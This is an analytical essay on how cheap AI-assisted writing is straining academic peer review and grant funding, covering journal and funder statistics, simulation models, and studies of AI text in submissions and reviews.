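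The loop clearly hurts authors and reviewers, who spend more effort on papers that the journal rejects. Readers could end up better or worse off. Some authors underrate their own work, so a journal that attracts more speculative submissions may find good papers it would otherwise have missed. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* (Feliciani, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes an older simulation with a similar pattern, in which a journal's quality rises with submissions up to a saturation point and then falls.

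Bergstrom and Gross also simulate desk rejection. At a single journal, reviewers get fewer papers, authors submit fewer that the journal will turn down, and readers get better ones. The benefit is smaller when the editor's quick judgment is less accurate. So checking a smaller share of papers (step 4) can sometimes prevent the losses in step 5, by leaving reviewers enough time to do their work properly.

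Competing journals are likely to desk-reject too few papers, because they draw on the same reviewers. A journal that sends out a doubtful paper gets the whole benefit of the review, but all the journals suffer when the reviewer gets tired.

Bichler and Gopal's *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models a different feedback loop, in which a journal loses credibility by accepting too many worthless papers. Publication there then does less for an author's career, so good authors stop submitting and the share of worthless papers grows. Past a certain amount of junk, the journal's credibility collapses suddenly. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a model in which authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to get accepted. When the second kind becomes easier to produce, authors start switching to it while most reviewers are still careful, so an editor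 who waits until reviews are visibly worse could notice the problem late.

There is little evidence yet that these loops are running. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an estimate, from 18,787 submissions, that the link between acceptance and later citations has weakened. Less accurate reviewing would weaken it, but researchers may also be finding more papers as preprints and giving less weight to where they appear.

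### Papers that nobody reads

Desk rejection helps only if the editor can tell something about a paper from a quick look. Fourie considers the harder case, where papers look alike and expert reviewers read a random quarter of them, judging those without error. The journal can reject the rest unread or screen them with a fast tool that passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones.

Suppose 20 out of 100 papers are good. If the journal rejects the unread papers, it publishes 5, all of them good, and misses 15. With the tool, it publishes about 16 good papers and 12 bad ones. If 60 out of 100 are good, the journal publishes 15 good papers and misses 45 when it rejects the unread ones, and publishes about 49 good papers and 6 bad ones with the tool.

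Fourie measures the value of the journal's approval as the gap between the chance that an approved paper is good and the chance that an unapproved one is. When 20% of papers are good, this gap is 0.84 if the journal rejects unread papers and 0.52 if it uses the tool. When 60% are good, it is 0.47 with rejection and 0.64 with the tool. The tool gives the larger gap when more than about 41% of papers are good.

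Rejecting papers unread always gives the journal a cleaner set of publications. But if good papers are common, it leaves many of them unpublished, and readers can no longer assume that an unpublished paper is worse. This is a problem for the simple form of step 4. Crude marks do more damage in a field full of weak submissions than in a strong one, and a strong field could move towards that state as papers take less effort to write.

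### Can knowledge fall under the best editor?

Poor editorial rules could explain some of these losses. In *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the economist Peter Achim works out how much verified knowledge a journal could produce if its editor always chose the best possible rules. Verified knowledge is the scientific value that review is expected to establish.

In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor can see only the scope of each submission, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. The editor announces in advance how thoroughly reviewers will examine submissions of each scope. An hour of review establishes more knowledge when the research is good, so the editor wants to direct reviewers towards the stronger researchers.

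Scope helps the editor do this because it is a signal that takes effort to produce. Suppose the review given to a large submission is worth 2 units more to a weak researcher than the review given to a small one, but the large submission takes 3 more units of effort to prepare. The weak researcher sends the small one. If AI cuts the extra effort to 0.3 units, the weak researcher sends the large one, unless the editor changes the rules.

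The editor could ask for even larger submissions, much as Spence's employer could ask for a longer letter. But here reviewers have to examine the extra material, which uses up the time the editor was trying to save. Or the editor could make the two kinds of review more alike, until the difference is worth less than 0.3, but reviewers would then spend too little time on strong research and too much on weak research.

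Achim proves that keeping a fixed difference between the two kinds of review eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. Once writing takes little enough effort, the most knowledge an editor can establish with a given amount of reviewer time stops rising and may fall.

Reviewers then add to the loss. They are volunteers, and in the model they give less time when each hour establishes less knowledge. If 10% more reviewer time would establish 5% more knowledge, then in the simplest version of Achim's formula the loss is a third larger than it would be if reviewers kept giving the same time.

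The decline may stop. If distinguishing stronger from weaker researchers is no longer worth the reviewers' time, the editor treats them all alike, and easier writing does no further damage. The decline continues if reviewers can handle large submissions from strong researchers relatively quickly, because treating researchers differently is then still worth the time.

The result reverses if the editor can see a paper's quality before assigning reviewers. Making papers easier to write then never reduces verified knowledge or reviewers' willingness to help, and it may increase both. The number of researchers is the same in both cases, so the damage in Achim's model occurs because the editor cannot see quality, not because there are too many papers. An institution could therefore suffer this damage even if submissions did not rise.

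In practice, editors can partly observe a paper's quality. Achim shows that any reliable early information about it, such as evidence on the methods used, lets the journal establish more knowledge, as do better checking tools. A fee that rises with scope can also replace some of the lost deterrent. The model does not show how easy writing has to become before the decline starts, and it assumes that AI does nothing to make reviewing easier. Achim also notes that researchers save effort when writing gets easier, so society overall could still gain while journals verify less.

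### Is reviewing capacity fixed?

Kuhle assumes that the time available for checking is fixed, but the pool of reviewers at NeurIPS grew along with submissions between 2014 and 2021. Journals seem to have found it harder to add reviewers. Achim cites data from a large manuscript submission system, where review invitations more than doubled over eight years while the share that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Twice as many invitations at half the acceptance rate produce about the same number of reviews, so reviewing capacity at these journals seems to have been nearly fixed or to have grown slowly, while editors worked much harder to find reviewers.

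Higher pay for referees might help, though Fourie doubts it would help much, because referees earn little or nothing and do the work for reasons that money does not easily change. Bergstrom and Gross are more hopeful, and point to recent trials in which modest payments made reviews faster, at least for a while. Reviewing capacity could also shrink. Authors and reviewers are often the same people, and Kuhle notes that writing more papers leaves them less time for checking.

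Kuhle's model fits courts and many public agencies less well than it fits a journal, because they can't ignore what they receive. If their staff can't keep up, the likely result is longer queues or less careful review of each case.

### Is checking reliable?

Kuhle and Fourie both assume in their models that an expert who checks a paper always finds the truth. Actual reviews are much less reliable. In the model in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a single full review has a correlation of only about 0.54 with a paper's quality. Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study, and some of the drafts went to a journal the agents had founded. Referees who saw only the text could hardly tell flawed drafts from corrected ones, flagging 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected ones.

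Kuhle shows that the range of authors whom readers check still narrows from both sides when checks miss some errors. But the range starts out narrower than it would if checks caught every error. If checks catch half of false papers, and V and D are 1 and 2 as before, checking an author with a reputation below 0.5 does more harm than good on average, even if it takes no time, because too many false papers pass. Readers would have ignored these authors before AI as well. Unreliable checking therefore weakens the case that institutions have much to lose, though it also means they were already making more mistakes.

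### How crude a guide is reputation?

In Kuhle's model, reputation is accurate by definition. An author with a reputation of 0.7 is right 70% of the time, and everyone knows it. When writing takes almost no effort and readers choose papers by reputation alone, 83% of the papers they use are correct, compared with 58% of all papers. But they miss the 29% of correct papers that come from authors with lower reputations.

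Real reputations are less exact. Kuhle cites an experiment in which referees judged the same paper under different names. When only its Nobel prize-winning co-author was named, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when the paper was anonymous and 65% when only a junior co-author was named. The name had a large effect even though the referees had the whole paper in front of them. A reader may reasonably expect more from a laureate, and the experiment doesn't show which group of referees was closest to the truth. It also doesn't show whether people rely on names more when they are overloaded, because these referees were reading the paper as reviewers.

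Reputations can also go out of date, which Kuhle's model leaves out. Readers who trust an author stop checking that author's work, so they are slow to notice if it gets worse. An established researcher who began to rely carelessly on AI could keep a good name for years. Newcomers who do good work struggle to build a reputation, because nobody checks enough of their work to find out that it is good.

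Hiding authors' names from reviewers does not solve this, because readers can still see the names afterwards. Fourie compares two groups of authors, one with 20% good papers and the other with 30%. If the journal rejects unread papers, readers rate the second group's unpublished papers 8.5 percentage points more likely to be good than the first group's. If the journal uses the fast tool, the gap is only 3.4 points, because an unapproved paper is then more likely to have failed a test. For two strong groups, with 80% and 90% good papers, the tool widens the gap from 12.1 points to 19.6.

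## Screening and review at journals and conferences

Journals have dealt with the extra papers mainly by turning more of them away without review, known as desk rejection. Many journals use ScholarOne software to receive manuscripts and invite reviewers. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News*, reports that these journals made 43% more decisions in 2025 than in 2022, but 72% more desk rejections. Editors desk-rejected 1.69 papers for each one they accepted in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. Those figures imply that acceptances grew by only about 17%.

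This roughly matches step 4 of the argument for decline, since a growing share of papers gets only a quick look. Josh Dahl, who manages ScholarOne, treats desk rejections as a rough guide to the quality of submissions. But editors would also desk-reject more papers if quality had stayed the same and reviewers had become harder to find.

### Growth in submissions

In the first quarter of 2026, journals on ScholarOne received 33% more submissions than a year earlier, after a rise of 17% the year before. Springer Nature's submissions grew by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million, according to Research Information's *Springer Nature reports growth in submissions, usage and OA publishing*. Elsevier's grew by about 20% in 2025 and by over 20% again in the first half of 2026, while the number of articles it published rose only 7%, according to the transcript of *Half Year Results 2026* from RELX,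 Elsevier's parent company. Growth on the preprint server arXiv was slower, at 14.3%, from 248,823 papers in 2024 to 284,486 in 2025, according to Achim.

Machine learning conferences have grown even faster. Kusumegi and colleagues analysed 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, and ICLR 2026 had about 19,000.

Elsevier also publishes counts of the people who handle its papers, so one can compare growth in work with growth in reading capacity. The 2022 figures below come from RELX's *Elsevier in Numbers*, and the 2025 figures come from Elsevier's page *Advancing human progress together*.

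| Elsevier journals | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | almost 2.7 million | 4.2 million | +56% |
| Articles published | over 600,000 | 795,000 | +32% |
| Reviewers | almost 1.4 million | 1.9 million | +36% |
| Editors | 32,000 | 37,000 | +16% |

Submissions rose by about 15% per reviewer and about 35% per editor, as one would expect if editors are stopping more papers before they reach reviewers.

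Some of this growth would have happened without AI. Erik Engstrom, RELX's chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that Elsevier's submissions used to grow at a high single-digit rate. At 8% a year, submissions would have risen from 2.7 million in 2022 to about 3.4 million in 2025. On that estimate, the old trend accounts for roughly half of the actual increase to 4.2 million.

The new half isn't all due to AI either. Engstrom mentions AI-type productivity tools as one cause among several, along with more researchers, more research spending and authors who prefer well-known publishers because they worry about research integrity. Some of the growth after 2022 may also be catching up. RELX reported that Elsevier's submissions in 2021 stayed at the high level they had reached in 2020, and they only "returned to strong growth" in 2023, according to Research Professional News' *Relx made 2023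 net profit of £1.79 billion on revenue of £9.16bn* (2024). Engstrom expects growth to settle in the low double digits, which is still faster than before.

The same paper can also be submitted more than once. If one Elsevier journal rejects a paper and the author sends it to another, Elsevier presumably counts two submissions. It published about 22% of submissions in 2022 and 19% in 2025. If authors resubmitted every paper until a journal accepted it, that drop alone would raise the number of submissions per published article from about 4.5 to 5.3. Part of the growth in submissions may come from the same papers being submitted more often, which takes up editors' time even if researchers write no more than before.

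Small journals seem to have had the steepest rise in submissions. ScholarOne journals that received fewer than 15 submissions in a quarter of 2025 had an 81% increase in early 2026, compared with 20% for those receiving more than 1,500. Dahl thinks this could be low-effort AI work aimed at journals that can't screen it out, or legitimate growth in fields and countries that are new to publishing. Some of the increase may also be regression to the mean, since a journal with very few submissions in one quarter may have had an unusually slow quarter and will tend to receive more in the next, regardless of AI. Small journals often depend on part-time editors and volunteers, so they have the least capacity to handle more papers.

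### The search for reviewers

As submissions rose, reviewers became harder to recruit. Achim reports that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, figures that cover invitations sent through ScholarOne. Getting one reviewer now takes 4.5 invitations, up from 2.3 in 2018, according to American Nurse's *The Writing Mind*. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never reply.

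The pool of reviewers grew by 54% over the same period, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary of Silverchair's data. If the number of accepted invitations stayed about level, the average person in the pool now agrees to about a third fewer reviews. People may be tired of reviewing, or editors may be inviting many people who were never likely to accept. Silverchair leans partly towards the second explanation, because the methods editors use most to find reviewers have the lowest acceptance rates, and inviting someone the editor already knows has the highest. Researchers in East and Southeast Asia accept more often than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe.

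AI can't have started this decline. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals where the share of review invitations that led to a finished review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. AI has added papers to a system already short of willing reviewers, and it is hard to say how much better reviewing would be now without AI.

### The papers one journal received

Total submissions show little about what the extra papers are like. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied 6,957 first submissions to *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, and 10,389 reviews of them, from January 2021 to February 2026. All four are editors at the journal, including the editor-in-chief, so they could see papers it never published.

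The researchers scored each text with Pangram, a commercial AI detector whose maker supported the study with research credits. A score of 0 means the detector judges that a person wrote the text, and 1 means it judges that AI wrote all of it. For submissions, they scored the abstract. Because abstracts are short, these scores reflect both how much of the text looks AI-written and how sure the detector is. They also scored the full text of 230 manuscripts. Papers with an AI-written abstract usually had AI text throughout, although abstract and full-text scores matched only loosely for individual papers. Nearly all the abstracts from before ChatGPT scored as human, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the trend.

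The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so if AI was already adding papers in 2023, its true effect is larger. Submissions rose 20% during the Covid-19 pandemic. After ChatGPT appeared, the number of submissions with little or no AI text fell, and the number with more AI text rose. By February 2026, most abstracts showed some AI use.

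Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI caused nearly all of the growth, but the counts do not quite establish this. An author who would have submitted a paper anyway, but now uses an LLM to polish the abstract, moves from the human group to the AI group without adding to the total. If the journal had grown for some other reason while its authors started using AI, the graph would look much the same.

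The study also found that the abstracts became harder to read. Their Flesch Reading Ease scores, which are based on the length of words and sentences, were 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. Scores had changed little between 2013 and ChatGPT's launch. Abstracts with more AI text used more jargon and abstract nouns, such as "operationalization", but they also had less passive voice, fewer hedges and more specific details.

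Colleagues who reviewed the study asked whether such formulas measure good writing at all, which is a fair question because an abstract full of long words can be precise. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI puts "a kind of sheen" on articles whose underlying argument isn't quite there. Her impression is compatible with the study's finding, since text can sound polished and still be tiring to read.

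### How the editors responded

At *Organization Science*, a managing editor first checks for plagiarism and similar problems. A deputy editor then decides whether a paper deserves further attention, and a senior editor who knows the subject better can still reject it without review. The table shows outcomes for papers submitted after ChatGPT's launch, grouped by the AI score of the abstract. The last row is calculated from the study's counts.

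| AI score of the abstract | Below 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.70 | Above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Desk-rejected | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Invited to revise | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Invited to revise, among papers sent to reviewers | 21% | 21% | 13% | 10% |

Papers with light AI use, scoring between 0.15 and 0.30, did slightly better than those with less AI text, though the difference in invitations to revise could be due to chance. Above 0.30, papers' prospects worsened quickly.

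The 3.2% figure is probably a little low. Of the 144 papers in the top group that went to reviewers, 46 had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, presumably because most were recent and still under review. If they fare like the others in their group, the final rate would be nearer 5%, still well under half the rate for papers with little AI text.

Editors do not seem to have rejected these papers simply because they disliked the style. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, some with a lot of AI text and some with little, the link between AI text and rejection was no longer statistically significant. If editors had been marking down AI style as such, an author's AI-heavy papers should have done worse than the same author's other papers. An author's less readable papers still did worse. Gartenberg and colleagues also think editors were unlikely to have recognised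 the papers as AI-written, but this is weaker evidence, because by 2025 many academics thought they could spot ChatGPT's prose.

The comparison can also be too weak to detect a real difference, since it draws only on authors who submitted more than once and changed how much AI they used. Even so, it changes how to read the 69.6% in the table, which mostly reflects who submits papers full of AI text. Those authors were probably facing rejection anyway, and a person with a weak paper may be more inclined to ask an LLM for help with it. Gartenberg and colleagues add that editors may also be biased for or against particular authors, which the data can't separate from the quality of their work. The distinction hardly matters for the journal's workload, because somebody still has to reject the papers, but it matters a great deal for the claim that AI makes research worse. The study gives little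 support to the idea that an author's paper gets worse because an LLM wrote the abstract.

Teams based entirely at institutions outside the main English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after adjusting for AI score, readability, the editor and the date. AI text did not narrow this gap. Some of the gap may reflect topic, theory or method instead of language, but the finding casts doubt on the hope that LLMs will open journals to people who struggle with written English. Kusumegi and colleagues found that such researchers post many more preprints once they use LLMs, but at this journal AI text did not improve each paper's chances.

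With only a quick look, the editors still rejected most of the papers they would have considered weak before 2022. But the study measured weakness by the editors' own decisions, and no independent panel judged the papers they desk-rejected. The study therefore couldn't detect whether the editors also rejected some good papers in the rush.

Screening also took more work. Papers scoring above 0.30 made up about a quarter of submissions but a third of desk rejections, 736 out of 2,240. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, so the load on each editor stayed level or fell, though some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

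Like the growth of the NeurIPS reviewer pool, this counts against the assumption that reading capacity is fixed. But a journal whose name helps careers can find volunteers more easily than one with a part-time editor and 15 submissions a quarter. Time spent rejecting a quickly made manuscript is also time not spent helping a promising one, as Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III*, an essay by the same four editors, points out.

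### Pressure to publish

Making papers easier to write increases submissions only if authors want to submit more. Many business schools count publications in a fixed list of journals when they decide on promotions, and some pay bonuses for them. The best-known list, from the University of Texas at Dallas, has 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. The university ranks the top 100 business schools by how much they publish in those journals.

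Gartenberg and colleagues used the list to test whether such incentives affect the response to AI. Schools rarely announce their publication incentives, so the researchers inferred them from behaviour. They identified 48 schools whose output in the listed journals rose unusually strongly after the ranking began in 2005. They matched each with a school that had published about as much before then but responded less. Since the classification uses data only up to 2020, ChatGPT can't have influenced it.

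After ChatGPT's launch, the responsive schools each sent *Organization Science* about 0.1 more papers a month than their matches did, or a little over one extra paper a year. The increase came entirely from papers with more AI text, which suggests that AI and the pressure to publish combined to produce it.

Most of the increase, though, came from papers scoring 0.15 to 0.30, which did as well with editors as human-written ones. Papers scoring above 0.70 contributed only about a seventh of it. When the study left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the total effect fell by a third and was only borderline significant. So publication pressure seems to bring in more papers, but mostly ordinary ones written with some AI help. It does not fully explain the large number of weak papers. Perhaps authors with little chance at this journal now think it is worth submitting.

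The editors' essay also explains why universities rely on publication counts. A promotion committee includes people from other fields and reports to a provost who is even further from the subject. These people cannot judge the work closely, but they can count papers. When a paper in a top journal took years to produce, the count carried some information about the person. It was a costly signal in Spence's sense, and AI weakens it as it weakened the tailored cover letter.

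### Reviewers who use AI

Reviewers also use LLMs, often without disclosing it. In Silverchair's survey, 53% of reviewers said they use AI for peer review tasks, most of them without guidance from the publisher. According to NISO, most journals give reviewers no guidance on AI, so it is often unclear whether a reviewer who doesn't disclose AI use is breaking a rule.

Detectors undercount AI use in peer review because they can only examine the text. At *Organization Science*, over 30% of recent reviews typed into the submission system showed some AI writing. The figure leaves out the 21% of reviews uploaded as PDFs. A review would count as human-written if the reviewer asked an LLM what was wrong with the paper and put the answer in their own words. It would also count if the reviewer wrote it after reading an AI summary instead of the manuscript, which may affect the quality of the review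 more than who wrote the sentences.

The share is higher at ICLR, which publishes its reviews. Pangram classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half, according to *Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). Pangram sells the detector, so it has an interest in the result. Only 9% of the papers were more than half AI text. Reviewers apparently relied more on AI for writing than authors did, the opposite of the pattern at *Organization Science*. This might be partly because conference reviewers get several papers at once with a short common deadline.

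If 21% of reviews were fully AI-generated and were spread randomly across papers with about four reviews each, roughly 60% of papers would have at least one. About one in five would have two or more, and almost none would have only AI reviews. Most editors would therefore still have a human opinion to consult, but often fewer human opinions than reviews.

Gartenberg and colleagues measured how AI changes a review by comparing reviews of the same manuscript and adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits. AI reviews were about 27 words longer on an average of about 1,120, a difference within the margin of error, but they were much harder to read.

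The study also counted words related to theory, contribution, clarity, data and statistical methods, and found that AI reviews focused more on theory and less on data, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reviews that AI had mostly written also resembled one another more in the mix of topics they covered. Counting words is a crude way to measure what a reviewer noticed, but the shift is worrying because a reviewer can comment on a paper's theory after reading only the introduction, while questions about the sample or the measurements are the most likely to uncover a false result.

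The editors' decisions did not change detectably. A paper whose reviews were all AI-written was 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to be rejected than one with only human reviews, but the uncertainty is around 12 points either way, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Gartenberg and colleagues think that editors are probably ignoring the AI reviews and relying on the human ones or on their own judgment. The result would also look the same if AI reviews gave much the same recommendations as human ones. If editors are ignoring the AI reviews, they are doing part of the missing reviewers' job, and the journal gets less expert reading than its number of reviews suggests.

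These are reviews that a person submits as their own. Some conferences have begun to commission machine reviews openly, which raises different questions.

### Errors that get through

Nearly all articles that *Organization Science* has published since 2021 have abstracts that score below 0.15, and the rest score between 0.15 and 0.30. This is somewhat reassuring, but papers take a long time to go from submission to print, so most of the recent surge hasn't appeared yet.

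Gartenberg and colleagues searched for papers that *Organization Science* had rejected and found few of them in print. Of the AI-heavy papers (those scoring above 0.70), 1.9% had appeared in another journal, about 8 of 412, but none in a top journal. Of the human-written papers (those scoring below 0.15), 0.8% had appeared elsewhere, about 33 of 4,180. The counts are small, so the difference could easily change as more papers are published. But the human-written group includes most of the papers from 2021 and 2022, which have had longer to be published, so one would expect it to have the higher rate. Some journals seem to be accepting papers that *Organization Science* rejects, and Dahl finds submissions growing fastest at the less selective journals.

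Anyone can check whether a cited work exists. LLMs produce references to works that don't exist because they generate text that looks like a reference, with plausible authors, title and journal, without necessarily looking anything up. An author who drafts with an LLM may not notice, and neither may the reviewers. Dahl adds that a reviewer who is short of time and also using AI may be even less likely to catch the error. If an invented reference is published, nobody looked it up along the way. The paper's results may still be correct, but readers have reason to wonder whether other parts of it were checked.

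People disagree about how serious this is. Dahl says that an author who misses such a reference hasn't fabricated a citation in any meaningful, intentional sense, and that the statements authors sign at submission don't deal with this cleanly. A reader from the humanities objected in the comments that a reference list is supposed to contain works the author has read, or at least consulted. On that view, the author made a false statement by listing the work, whoever typed the reference.

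arXiv takes something close to the stricter view. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors who leave in incontrovertible evidence of unchecked LLM output, such as invented references or a chatbot's offer to make further changes, face a one-year ban. After that, arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. In a statement that DSHR's Blog quotes, Dietterich explains that with such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper."

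The rule uses an error that takes a minute to verify as a proxy for errors that might take a week. That is sensible, but it catches only careless authors. An author who checks the references can still make up the rest. Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, used an AI writing tool from OpenAI to write up an experiment that had never taken place, which took 54 seconds. A reviewer who has only the text can look for inconsistencies, but can't see that there was no experiment. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, says that its volunteer moderators often can't recognise poor AI-generated papers from the abstract, or even from skimming the full text.

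## Telling grant proposals apart

Journal editors complain mostly about weak papers, but research funders increasingly find that nearly all the proposals they receive look good. Even reviewers with time to read every proposal carefully could struggle to say which were best, so more reading capacity alone would not solve the problem.

### Scores near the funding line

The Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, a European Union scheme for researchers with a doctorate, are the clearest case. Expert evaluators each score a proposal separately, then agree on a joint score out of 100. It needs at least 70 to qualify, and the European Commission funds the highest-ranked proposals.

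A different set of evaluators would usually give the same proposal a somewhat different score. Suppose a panel's score lands within 4 points of what a proposal deserves about two times in three, and the funding line is 90. A proposal that deserves 98 then wins a grant about 98% of the time, one that deserves 91 about 60%, and one that deserves 89 about 40%. Luck matters most for proposals near the line, so it decides more grants when more proposals are near the line.

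The table shows how many outstanding proposals win a grant on average when the same panel reviews 100 proposals, of which 10 are outstanding and 90 merely good.

| Scores that the proposals deserve | Funder can afford 16 grants | Funder can afford 10 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding 92, good 80 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Outstanding 94, good 90 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The two columns are close to the real success rates for Marie Curie fellowships, which fell from 16.4% in 2024 to 9.6% in 2025, according to Science|Business' *"Coin toss" competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. In the example, fewer grants make the panel miss about one more outstanding proposal in ten, while bunched scores make it miss about five more. With both, the panel still picks three times as many outstanding proposals as a lottery, which would pick one.

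The harm depends on why the scores bunched together. If AI helped people with ordinary ideas plan better projects, the funder loses little by funding them. If AI improved only the writing, the projects differ in quality as much as before, and two thirds of the grants go to weaker projects.

### Too many excellent proposals

Scores for Marie Curie proposals have bunched together. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, found that only about 5% of proposals in the 2025 round scored below 70, compared with about 20% in earlier years. The Commission funded 1,610 applicants in that round. It gave a certificate called the Seal of Excellence to 9,847 others it could not afford to fund, about six for every grant (European Commission, *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers*, 2026). Some proposals that scored 97 went unfunded.

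Reviewers at NeurIPS were better at spotting poor work than at ranking good work. A grant panel that receives few poor proposals has to rely mostly on ranking good ones, which is the weaker skill.

Bulla and Mikula argue that AI has separated a proposal's form from its scientific substance, and they suggest funding lotteries as one response. The timing only partly fits their explanation. The social scientist Kevin Munger points out in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that the trend in their data was steady from 2018 to 2024 and jumped in 2025. Applicants already had ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Better models and wider use could explain the delay, but the pool of applicants also changed in 2025, and the scheme needed evaluators for thousands more proposals. New evaluators may score more generously.

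Munger also argues that better grant proposals do society less good than better papers. A paper contains knowledge, so readers gain if papers improve, even if journals choose among them at random. A more persuasive proposal only moves a fixed sum of money from one applicant to another. This is a little too strong, since writing a proposal can improve the plan for a project, but the point holds for effort spent on persuasion. Munger admits to being bitter about having a proposal rejected.

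### Why applications rose

In April 2026, Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), published an analysis in *Nature* of applications to 12 research funders. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 2025 they were 57% above the 2022 level, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for Marie Curie fellowships.

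By these figures, applications grew by about a third in 2025 alone. Wilsdon thinks generative AI probably accounts for a significant part of the growth, because the sharp increases began soon after ChatGPT's launch. But the two also write that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" how AI use affects volume and quality, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026).

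Marie Curie applications rose from 10,360 to 17,066 in 2025, and about half came from researchers based outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). The EU was then running a campaign called Choose Europe to attract researchers, while the United States was cutting science funding and restricting immigration. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* gives these as the likely reasons for the surge, but notes that the EU does not publish applicants' nationalities, so outsiders cannot check.

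The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, offers a useful comparison because it runs separate schemes for researchers at different career stages. Applicants to all of them have access to the same chatbots, but the numbers moved very differently in 2026:

- Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, drew 7,710 applications in October, up 60% in a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026).
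- Advanced Grants, for established researchers, drew 3.9% more than in 2025, according to the ERC (2026).
- Consolidator Grants, for those in mid-career, drew 2% fewer, according to ERC (2026) figures from January.

Applications for ERC Starting Grants rose by 60% just after the ERC widened eligibility. Researchers could previously apply between two and seven years after their doctorate, and now they can apply at any time in the first ten years, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). That doubles the number of eligible years, so the rise could have happened without AI.

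The flat figures for the other two schemes do not rule out AI either. Both had grown quickly before 2026. Naddaf (2025) reported in *Nature* that Advanced Grant applications in 2025 were 82% above their 2023 level. The ERC also temporarily bars applicants whose last proposal scored badly, so a surge in one year means more people are barred the next.

Smaller budgets account for part of the fall in success rates. The ERC expects to award 373 Starting Grants from the latest round, down from 421, because the budget fell from €705 million to €594 million, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). The success rate will be about 4.8%, down from 8.8% the year before. It would have been 5.5% with the old number of grants and 7.8% with the old number of applications, so the rise in applications caused most of the fall.

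At UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, the fall in awards lowered the success rate about as much as the rise in applications did. Applications rose by more than 80% over seven years while awards halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. The rise in applications alone would have cut the success rate to about 55% of its old level, and the fall in awards halved it again. Researchers also look elsewhere when national funders make fewer awards. Nicola Dengo, a former president of Eurodoc, which represents early-career researchers, described European funding as a "golden ticket" for people from countries that might not otherwise look to Europe.

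### Do AI-assisted proposals resemble each other?

Application counts do not show whether AI changes what people propose. Funders usually keep rejected proposals confidential, so most researchers can study only funded ones. For *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), Qian, Wen and colleagues got access to about 5,700 proposals from two large American universities, dated 2021 to 2025, including rejected ones. About 4,100 went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other basic science. Qian and colleagues also analysed the public abstracts of 131,000 grants that the two agencies awarded.

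One study estimated the share of sentences in each grant abstract that an LLM had modified, using much the same word comparison that Kusumegi and colleagues used on preprints. From 2023 the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and another in which the share centred on about 10% to 15%.

Qian and colleagues then measured how distinctive each abstract was. They used software to turn the abstracts into lists of numbers representing their content, and calculated each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. At both agencies, abstracts with more AI text were closer to recently funded work, among submissions as well as awards. Awards with heavy AI use (the 75th percentile) ranked lower in distinctiveness than those with light use (the 25th), by about 5 points out of 100 at NSF and 4 at NIH. This difference is small for one grant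 but could add up across a portfolio. The pattern held when they compared proposals by the same investigator.

NIH proposals with heavy AI use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded, but Qian and colleagues found no significant link at NSF. NIH projects with more AI text produced about 5% more publications, but not significantly more highly cited ones.

The contrast between the agencies is less firm than it sounds. The NSF sample was small, and its margin of error just includes an effect as large as the one at NIH. The NIH result is also fragile, because it appears only when the model compares each investigator's proposals with one another. Across different investigators, the link was weaker and could be due to chance, perhaps because weaker applicants use LLMs more, which would hide a benefit. But the model also seems to count a proposal once for each investigator on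 it, so one team's success could count several times and make the result look more certain than it is.

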